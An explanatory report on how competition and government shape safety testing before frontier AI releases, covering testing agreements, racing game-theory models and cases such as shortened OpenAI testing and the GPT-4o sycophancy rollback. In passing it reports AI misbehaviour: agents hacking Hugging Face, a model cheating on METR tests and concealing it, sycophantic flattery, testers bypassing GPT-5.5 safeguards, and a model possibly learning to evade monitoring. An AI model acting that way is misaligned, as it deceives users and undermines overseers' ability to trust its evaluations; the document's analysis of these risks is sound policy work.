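# Government and commercial incentives in setting safety standards for frontier AI releases

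## Who decides when a frontier AI model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States. Release means making a model available outside the company, whether to selected customers or to everyone. For the most part, the company decides when a model is safe enough to release, while its rivals prepare releases of their own. *AI #195*, published by the newsletter writer Zvi on 19 November 2026, lists recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

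Many proposals to change this arrangement rest partly on the claim that competition makes companies do too little to assess risk. A firm that spends another two months on testing may lose customers to a firm that doesn't, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI in November and called it a "public nuisance", according to *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026).

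The other claim is that a government body is better placed than the companies to set the standard and to mediate between the groups a release affects: rival developers, customers, businesses that someone might use the model to attack, and the general public.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real". He also thinks that a "race to the top", in which firms copy each other's good practices to win staff and customers, can counteract it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, relays an objection about government from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei worries at length about whether AI will behave but never asks what would keep regulators honest once they had the power to shut it down.

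### From training to general release

Anthropic's next frontier model is a useful case because the company has announced several decisions about it before starting training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, from November 2026 to January 2027. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's essay, attributes the delay to work on better protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) and improving its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Dozens of technical staff have already moved to this work, and more than 100 others are due to join them. Anthropic made the decision itself. No US official had to approve the original start date, and Anthropic will also decide whether January is soon enough.

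AI developers usually use a newly trained model inside the company, a practice called internal deployment, and one of its uses is building the next model. Freedom Bunker, which reposts news and commentary, reports that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems. Anthropic's new rule keeps a newly trained frontier model out of research on later models for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. Freedom Bunker describes the rule as already in force, while InfoCom describes a planned trial. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic chose when acting alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long. One would expect this if competition limits how cautious a single firm can be, though a first trial might also start short for practical reasons.

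Before a model is released, employees hold most of the evidence about it. Some companies also admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with access to staff and systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows "at least some form" of them. Employees can object to what they see, but executives decide whether to release the model. Farrell cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are in conflict with their executives over unreleased models, and that some staff want training to stop completely. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many colleagues agree with them. If the report is right that the models have been hard to control even in tests, the danger begins before any customer uses them.

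An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A risk assessment is a judgement, based on evaluations and other evidence, of how likely and how severe harm from the model would be. For example, it is an evaluation result that a model broke into six of ten practice networks. It is a risk assessment that criminals would gain little from the model because they already have tools as good. Two people could accept the evaluation result and disagree about the risk assessment.

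The developer's own teams do much of the evaluating. Government testers may see the model too:

- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Under the agreements that Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, describes, it tests models before release and again afterwards. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers can measure what the model is capable of underneath. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and that CAISI has no permanent legal standing.
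- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a British government body that evaluates frontier models. It too depends on the developers' goodwill. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the two companies might not let it test their new models, which would make Anthropic's refusal its second within a month.

Either body can tell a company that a model worries it. Neither has the power to hold the model back.

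After seeing the test results, the company chooses safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, add automatic filters that watch for misuse, or reserve the most dangerous functions for customers it has vetted. It usually bases these choices on its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Executives then judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and they can hold back the release if they are not. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, but Freedom Bunker is a repost site, which makes it weak evidence for such a costly step.

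Many developers then release a model to a limited group of customers or partners before releasing it to everyone. The developer picks the group, monitors how they use the model, and widens access if nothing serious goes wrong. These early users see how the model behaves in their own work, but for test results they rely, like everyone else, on what the developer chooses or is required to publish, typically a system card that summarises its evaluations.

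General release is also the company's decision. Outsiders gain some power only afterwards, when customers can leave and governments or injured parties can sue. The company can still switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### The four parts of a safety standard

Someone has to define what counts as unsafe before an outsider can stop a release on safety grounds or a company can bind itself in advance. A safety standard does this by specifying the risk it covers, the test, the pass mark, and the consequence of failure.

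A hypothetical safety standard addresses the risk that a model enables people with no training in computer security to break into a company's network. An outside laboratory gives 40 such people eight hours each with the model and a copy of a typical office network. The model passes if at most two of them gain control of the network. If more succeed, the developer may not offer the model to anyone outside its own company until a changed version passes a new test.

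A safety standard leaves the release decision with the developer if it lacks a named risk, a specified test, a pass mark or a consequence for failing. Suppose a laboratory tests whether people can use a model to break into an office network, and seven succeed. Without a pass mark, the developer can call seven reassuringly low, a critic can call it alarming, and the release goes ahead because nothing in the standard settles the matter. With a pass mark but no consequence, everyone can agree that the model failed, and the developer can still release it. If the standard doesn't specify the test, the developer can try the model on three volunteers for an hour, which a dangerous model could easily pass. The absence of a named risk is harder to spot, because a standard with a test procedure, a pass mark and a penalty looks complete. But the developer can then choose which risk to test, such as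 whether the model insults its users, and pass comfortably while office networks remain as exposed as before.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is so far closer to a timetable for writing a safety standard than to a standard. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor may therefore arrive a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. The controls are supposed to cover "critical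 areas", but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor, notes that those areas have not been fully defined. Because the accord is non-binding, it carries no legal penalty for a company that falls short.

### Where standards come from

A company safety framework is the fastest kind of standard to write. The developer knows its own model best and can update the policy within weeks of a new finding, but it can loosen the policy just as fast, and it judges its own compliance.

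A voluntary agreement with government adds a second party to the release decision, though its terms may not be public. Examples include the CAISI testing agreements, the White House accord and a federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the framework in August. A month later the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it contained a pass mark.

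Technical standards come from standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose committees include experts from industry, government and elsewhere. A good technical standard describes a procedure exactly enough that two auditors following it should reach the same result. Committees tend to be slow, and compliance is optional unless a law or contract requires it. Much of this work remains to be done for frontier models. *EUA* (Folha de Pernambuco, 2026) reports that the accord's signatories stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal controls and plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the administration may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, run by the companies it regulates, to write safety and security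 standards.

Only a statute can bind a company that would rather not take part, but the statute need not spell out the whole standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A law of this type requires companies to have and disclose a safety policy but lets them choose much of the test and the pass mark. In Europe, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

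As of early December 2026, a US company can release a frontier model without federal approval. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states have acted first. The main House bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but with a Republican in the White House, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

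### Testing too little and judging too favourably

The claim that competition makes firms under-assess risk treats two different failures as one. In the earlier example of an invented network standard, two developers might each have a model that would let 17.5% of untrained people break in, or seven in 40 on average.

The first developer has nine days until launch, so it tests six volunteers instead of 40. None of them gets in, and the developer honestly reports that it found no problem. With this model, the chance that all six fail is 0.825 to the sixth power, or about 32%. Under the full test, which uses 40 people and allows at most two to get in, the same model would pass only about 2% of the time. The short test can therefore mislead the company even if nobody there is biased.

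The second developer runs the full test, and seven people get in. This gives it the evidence it needs, but it interprets that evidence in its own favour, reasoning that these volunteers were unusually able, that real networks have better defences, and that the risk is acceptable.

More testing would help the first developer. A rule could set a minimum number of volunteers, and if it also bound the developer's rivals, nobody would fall behind by taking the extra weeks. An independent reviewer would help less unless they could demand more data, since six volunteers and no break-ins may reassure an impartial reader too. The second developer could explain away the next result as it did this one, so the remedy is to set the pass mark before the results come in, or to give the judgement to someone with no stake in the launch.

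Amodei's proposals for legislation, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists them, include a measure for each problem. Compulsory risk assessments before training and internal deployment would make companies look for dangers more often. With independent testing and government authority to block an unsafe model, companies would no longer make the final judgement. The two problems can overlap, because a firm that suspects it won't like a test's result may decide not to run the test. In either case, outsiders see a clean report at release and later learn that the model is dangerous. To tell which problem occurred, an investigator would need the test records and the internal discussion of them, most of which stays inside the company.

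## Why competing firms may test less than they would like

A firm can know that brief testing is dangerous, wish that the whole industry tested fully, and still do best for itself by testing briefly. In an invented example, two firms share a market worth 20. If they release at the same time, each earns 10. If only one tests briefly, it releases earlier and earns 14, while the other earns 6. A firm's model has a 4% chance of causing a disaster after brief testing and a 1% chance after full testing. A disaster costs 200, of which the firm that built the model bears 20 and other people bear 180.

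A firm's expected payoff is its revenue minus its own expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is 0.8 after brief testing (a 4% chance of losing 20) and 0.2 after full testing (a 1% chance of losing 20).

| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | A 9.8, B 9.8 | A 5.8, B 13.2 |
| **Firm A tests briefly** | A 13.2, B 5.8 | A 9.2, B 9.2 |

If A expects B to test fully, A earns 13.2 by testing briefly and 9.8 by testing fully. If A expects B to test briefly, A earns 9.2 by testing briefly and 5.8 by testing fully. Either way, A earns 3.4 more by testing briefly, and B faces the same choice. So both test briefly and earn 9.2 each. If both tested fully, each would earn 9.8, and the expected harm from the two models together would be 4 instead of 16.

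The firms in this example judge the risk correctly. A safety-minded manager at firm A could show the board accurate figures and still fail to persuade it, because being the only firm to test fully costs A 3.4 and doesn't make B's model any safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trade-off in the AI industry.

### The prize and the harm to others

Firms in the example test briefly only because there is a prize for releasing first and most of the harm falls on other people. If each firm earned 10 whoever released first, brief testing would gain a firm nothing and cost it an extra 0.6 in expected losses, so both would test fully. If the prize remained but each firm bore the whole 200 of harm, brief testing would gain 4 in revenue and add 6 in expected losses, so full testing would be better whatever the rival did. Full testing becomes the better choice once a firm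 bears more than about 133 of the 200, and fines or liability would work by raising its share towards that point.

A monopoly would have more time to test because it has no rival to beat, but it could still test too little because some of the harm would fall on others. The example doesn't show this because testing is free in it. Suppose instead that full testing costs 2 in staff and computing power. Full testing would prevent 6 of expected harm but reduce the firm's own expected losses by only 0.6, so the firm would test only briefly.

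### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that disaster is avoided. At a level of 0.7, for example, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If disaster is avoided, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds a rival winning. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as disaster.

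Suppose that all teams can see each other's skill and that the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could win by choosing any level below 0.5. At full enmity it would, because it gets nothing if it loses. The leader is then sure to win only if it cuts its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.6 and still win. The runner-up then expects a payoff of 0.3 from letting the leader win, and it could not get more by undercutting. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

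Adding teams raises the danger because it shrinks the leading team's lead. If skills fall at random between 0 and 1, the better of two teams leads by a third on average, and the best of five leads by a sixth. At full enmity, the average chance of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Leads also shrink when teams differ little in skill, which is why Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more enmity are most dangerous where taking risks matters more than skill.

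Less obviously, *Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. If two teams at full enmity know neither their own skill nor the other's, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, because a higher level would reduce its chance of winning more than it would improve its chance of survival. The risk of disaster is then 50%, compared with 67% when both teams know both skill levels. With that knowledge, a team leading by more than 0.5 would choose a safety level above 0.5, but only a quarter of races have a lead that large. In the other three quarters, the teams can see that the race is close and take fewer precautions.

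These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, the teams choose once and cannot react to each other. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, the model also gives every team zero after a disaster, which assumes that the disaster harms them all equally. The teams don't consider harm to the public, so even a solution that suited all of them could be too risky for everyone else.

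### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much the prize and the shared risk each contribute. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, while the share for safety research is fixed at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. Finishing the period sooner improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

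In Gan's model, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would extend the time to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan chose the racing figures as inputs, taking the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and then setting how strongly the prize motivates labs so that they would choose 50%. The model can therefore show what would have to be true for labs to race this fast, but not whether they do.

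At that speed, a lab will not delay release by another month, even though doing so would lower the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Impatience for profits accounts for only 0.25 of those points, and another 0.5 arises because two thirds of the hazard a lab adds falls on its rivals' stakes. The prize must account for the remaining 7.5 points.

Removing the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each lab count all the hazard from its own research lowers it to 33%. The two reductions add up to more than the whole gap because each cause magnifies the other, as in the two-firm example. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for only 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. The effect of a policy aimed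 at the prize therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows.

The 6% depends on a common rule that cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a halt. If the rule is allowed to delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best it can achieve is 47%. On Gan's assumptions, the 47% seems a fairer guide to what a politically realistic agreement might achieve.

The labs in Gan's model choose how fast to move, not how long to test, but one result is relevant to testing standards. When Gan requires every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the labs put the remaining 75% into capability research. Risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, but would fall to 4.1% if the labs also moved at a common speed. Gan concludes that the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, could lower risk without slowing the race.

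### When holding back pays

Firms can also restrain themselves without an outside rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between zero and a maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the danger grows the further it goes. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", moving only as fast as the threshold.

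In one of their numerical examples, the threshold rises at half the maximum speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1; if both pace, at 0.5. What happens depends on how large the disaster risk from racing is. Since that risk grows during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant rate, on the same scale as profit growth, that would leave the racing firms equally well off:

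- Below 0.5, the extra growth is worth more than the danger. The firms would race even if they could make a binding agreement not to.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but either outcome can last. If each expects the other to pace, both pace. If each expects a race, both race.
- Above 1, a firm does better by holding back for a while even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

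The middle range resembles the two-firm example, except that the firms can avoid a race if each expects the other to slow down. At a risk of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a rival determined to race gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) is about firms that cannot restart once they stop. It begins with a public exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought so. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Their answers fit a situation where each firm would stop if, and only if, its rival did. Executives may also give such answers because doing so commits them to nothing, so the exchange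 is weak evidence of what either company would do.

In that model, the outcome depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to be a rational competitor rather than one that will never stop racing. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster. When it is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, endless racing becomes very unlikely.

### More firms, and where the models disagree

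In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between safety and being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). This may be why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it.

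This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that firms do not race forever when the risk is high enough. Much of the conflict probably depends on whether one firm's restraint reduces the danger it faces. If there are two firms and the risk depends only on the more advanced one, a leader that slows down is safer at least until its rival catches up. When many firms are competing, the danger stays almost the same if one drops out. The frontier AI industry, with its handful of developers, lies somewhere between these cases.

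The models also differ on whether rivals would follow one firm's example. According to UChicago Harris's account of their work, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Small steps, such as Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait, may have no effect on rivals, and can even make them speed up where the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's business.

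Gan mostly agrees that catastrophe becomes more likely as more labs race. The calculated chance is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures are based on a fixed total hazard divided among the labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, each lab may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Researchers disagree most sharply about the effect of firms knowing each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing rivals' capabilities makes matters worse. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and labs would slow to the coordinated pace. The timing of decisions explains most of the disagreement. Armstrong's teams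 choose once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that keep adjusting can also use it to reward restraint and punish cheating. Real developers keep adjusting, so the 2026 models fit them better on this point. However, *Racing to Ruin* finds that if each firm can quickly see that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers who copy whichever strategy has been working best. If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, developers in a short race for a large prize come to ignore it, against the common interest, when doing so carries a 33% to 78% risk of disaster. At lower risks, the group as a whole gains from ignoring safety, and at higher risks, developers choose safety without being required to. In a long race, developers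 can instead be more careful than a low risk warrants. A rule that helps in one kind of race could therefore do harm in the other.

### What would weaken the pressure

All these models assume that precaution slows firms down. The pressure to test less eases if safety work also improves the product. In the two-firm example, full testing becomes the better choice once it brings in more than 3.4 of extra revenue, for instance from customers who want a more reliable model. A test that catches a model deleting users' files plausibly helps both safety and sales, but a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon probably does much less for sales.

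A small commercial benefit from safety work isn't enough to prevent a race to the bottom, however. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that such a race can occur even when safety work speeds up development, provided the same money would buy more speed elsewhere. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and treats precautions as an "alignment tax" on development, though it also notes that they help determine whether the winner gets a valuable system or a ruinous one. In Gan's calculations, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

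Repeated competition can help as well. Suppose the two firms in the example face the same choice at every release, and each tests fully until it catches the other testing less, after which both test only briefly at every release. A firm that cheats gains 3.4 once and then loses 0.6 at each later release. Cheating leaves it no better off if it values each release at 85% or more of the one before it. Developers that release models every few months and expect to stay in business could well meet that condition. But the figure rises to 92% if the rival needs two releases to notice, and outsiders see little of a company's testing. The arrangement also fails if one release could decide the whole competition, because a firm that expects to win it would not expect to lose anything at later releases.

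Behaviour in such a game gives some support to the idea that restraint depends on rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A company's release decision involves boards, lawyers and far larger stakes, so the size of the effect may be different.

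A large lead can also remove the leader's reason to hurry. In the example, a firm that can test fully and still release first earns 13.8, against 13.2 for testing briefly. In Armstrong's model too, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can choose full safety. Fudenberg and Koh find, however, that a leader whose models are already far beyond what anyone can make safe may prefer to keep racing. And if the experiment is a guide, a wide gap makes the firms behind less careful, so one of them may release a dangerous model even if it never catches up.

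None of this shows how much testing competition has prevented. The broadest recent evidence on how experts see the problem comes from a Delphi study, in which panel members give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing each other's reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the study, which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition within five years at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures in place, the panel's estimate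 for competition was no longer above 10%.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The interval applies to the panel's average, so the true risk could lie well outside it. The definition also covers rivalry between states, so the 16.6% is not an estimate for companies alone. Many of the experts presumably know the argument that racing erodes safety, and their ratings may partly reflect it. The study is good evidence that informed people take competition seriously as a danger, but it does not measure how much testing companies skip because a rival is about to release a model.

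## How pressure to release distorts a firm's judgement of risk

The best-known evidence that a frontier developer cut its testing to keep up with rivals is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By 2025 they had days with each new model, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A current tester called this "reckless". The Financial Times's sources attributed the shorter testing to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to another summary, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

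OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He may be partly right, since an automated test that runs overnight can replace weeks of manual work, which makes calendar days a poor measure of effort. But automation helps much less with dangers that nobody has written a test for yet.

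Outside testers are more likely to miss a dangerous capability when time is short, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In one to three weeks, they can try existing tools and public benchmarks on a model and find its obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one or rerun one that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

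The Financial Times figures are now dated, and the record for newer models is incomplete. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects how long outside testers had with several Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported how long it had with GPT-5.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
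| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |

Outside testers had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the period in the EU code. Still, METR's four weeks with GPT-5 came after the Financial Times report, so testing periods have not shrunk steadily. The table covers only outside testers. OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol before previewing it in June 2026. For 2026 models, there is good evidence that outside testers sometimes get only days, but little evidence on whether the companies' own testing has become shorter.

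### Testing one version and releasing another

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was testing checkpoints, versions saved before a model was finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may usually be true, but the exceptions can only be found by testing the final models.

A related complaint was about testing for misuse. OpenAI had promised to train models further on specialised data and then test how much they could help with, for example, a biological weapon. The newspaper found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gives such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

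The clearest case from 2026 is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. Before the launch, testers at UK AISI took six hours to find a way round the model's safeguards, and it worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on outside testers it had engaged itself. It said they had confirmed that the new safeguards blocked every serious attack they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) rightly points out that the safeguards may well be robust, but that the public has only OpenAI's word for it. The configuration problem was unplanned, but OpenAI could presumably have delayed the launch to fix it and wait for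 a second government test.

More time for testing can make this problem worse. If the launch date is fixed, a longer test has to begin earlier, on a less finished model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change a lot in 20 business days. A rule on minimum testing time would therefore need to count from when the developer stops changing the model. This seems feasible, since OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

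Developers also decide which versions of a model need separate testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model running with more computing power. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter. This is a sensible way to save effort, provided that the people deciding what to test would accept a delay if they found one was needed.

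### Who sets the pass mark

OpenAI placed the GPT-5.6 models below "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework. One reason given in the system card is that, in testing, the models could not carry out a complete attack on hardened targets by themselves. OpenAI had defined the level, chosen the tests and judged the results. It may have done all of this honestly, but it wanted to sell the models while deciding, at each step, what would count as too dangerous.

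The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the limit a standard sets. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, and when it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If a standard had set the limit at, say, 24 hours, the estimate would have been under it only when cheating counted as failure. A developer who could choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could therefore pass the model without changing the limit.

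METR called none of the figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It also disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information.

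A company also decides which tests can stop a launch. In 2025 OpenAI had tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block releases. No pass mark applied to faults outside the blocking tests, so executives had to decide by weighing whatever other evidence they had.

### Users' approval against testers' doubts

OpenAI had to make such a decision in April 2025 and later described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 April it began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked good on its own. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

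Before the launch, the automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started to restore the old version.

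The user trial was a poor way to catch this fault because people tend to like flattery. A model that had learned to please users from their thumbs-up ratings in training would also do well in the trial. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on pleasing anyone, but OpenAI overruled it because it was subjective. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when user trials look good.

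OpenAI's account is strong evidence that user satisfaction, a commercial measure, can outweigh a warning inside a company. It is weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline, and a monopolist that wanted satisfied subscribers could make the same mistake. Although the account is the company's own, OpenAI had little reason to invent a story in which its executives were wrong to overrule its testers.

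### No sign of danger taken for safety

GPT-4o's test results looked good partly because none of the tests measured the fault. A clean result is little evidence about a danger that nobody tested for, and it can mislead even when somebody did. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and was partly reassured, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch worse tendencies too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would be more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A team with a launch date would be strongly tempted to read that drop in faults as good news.

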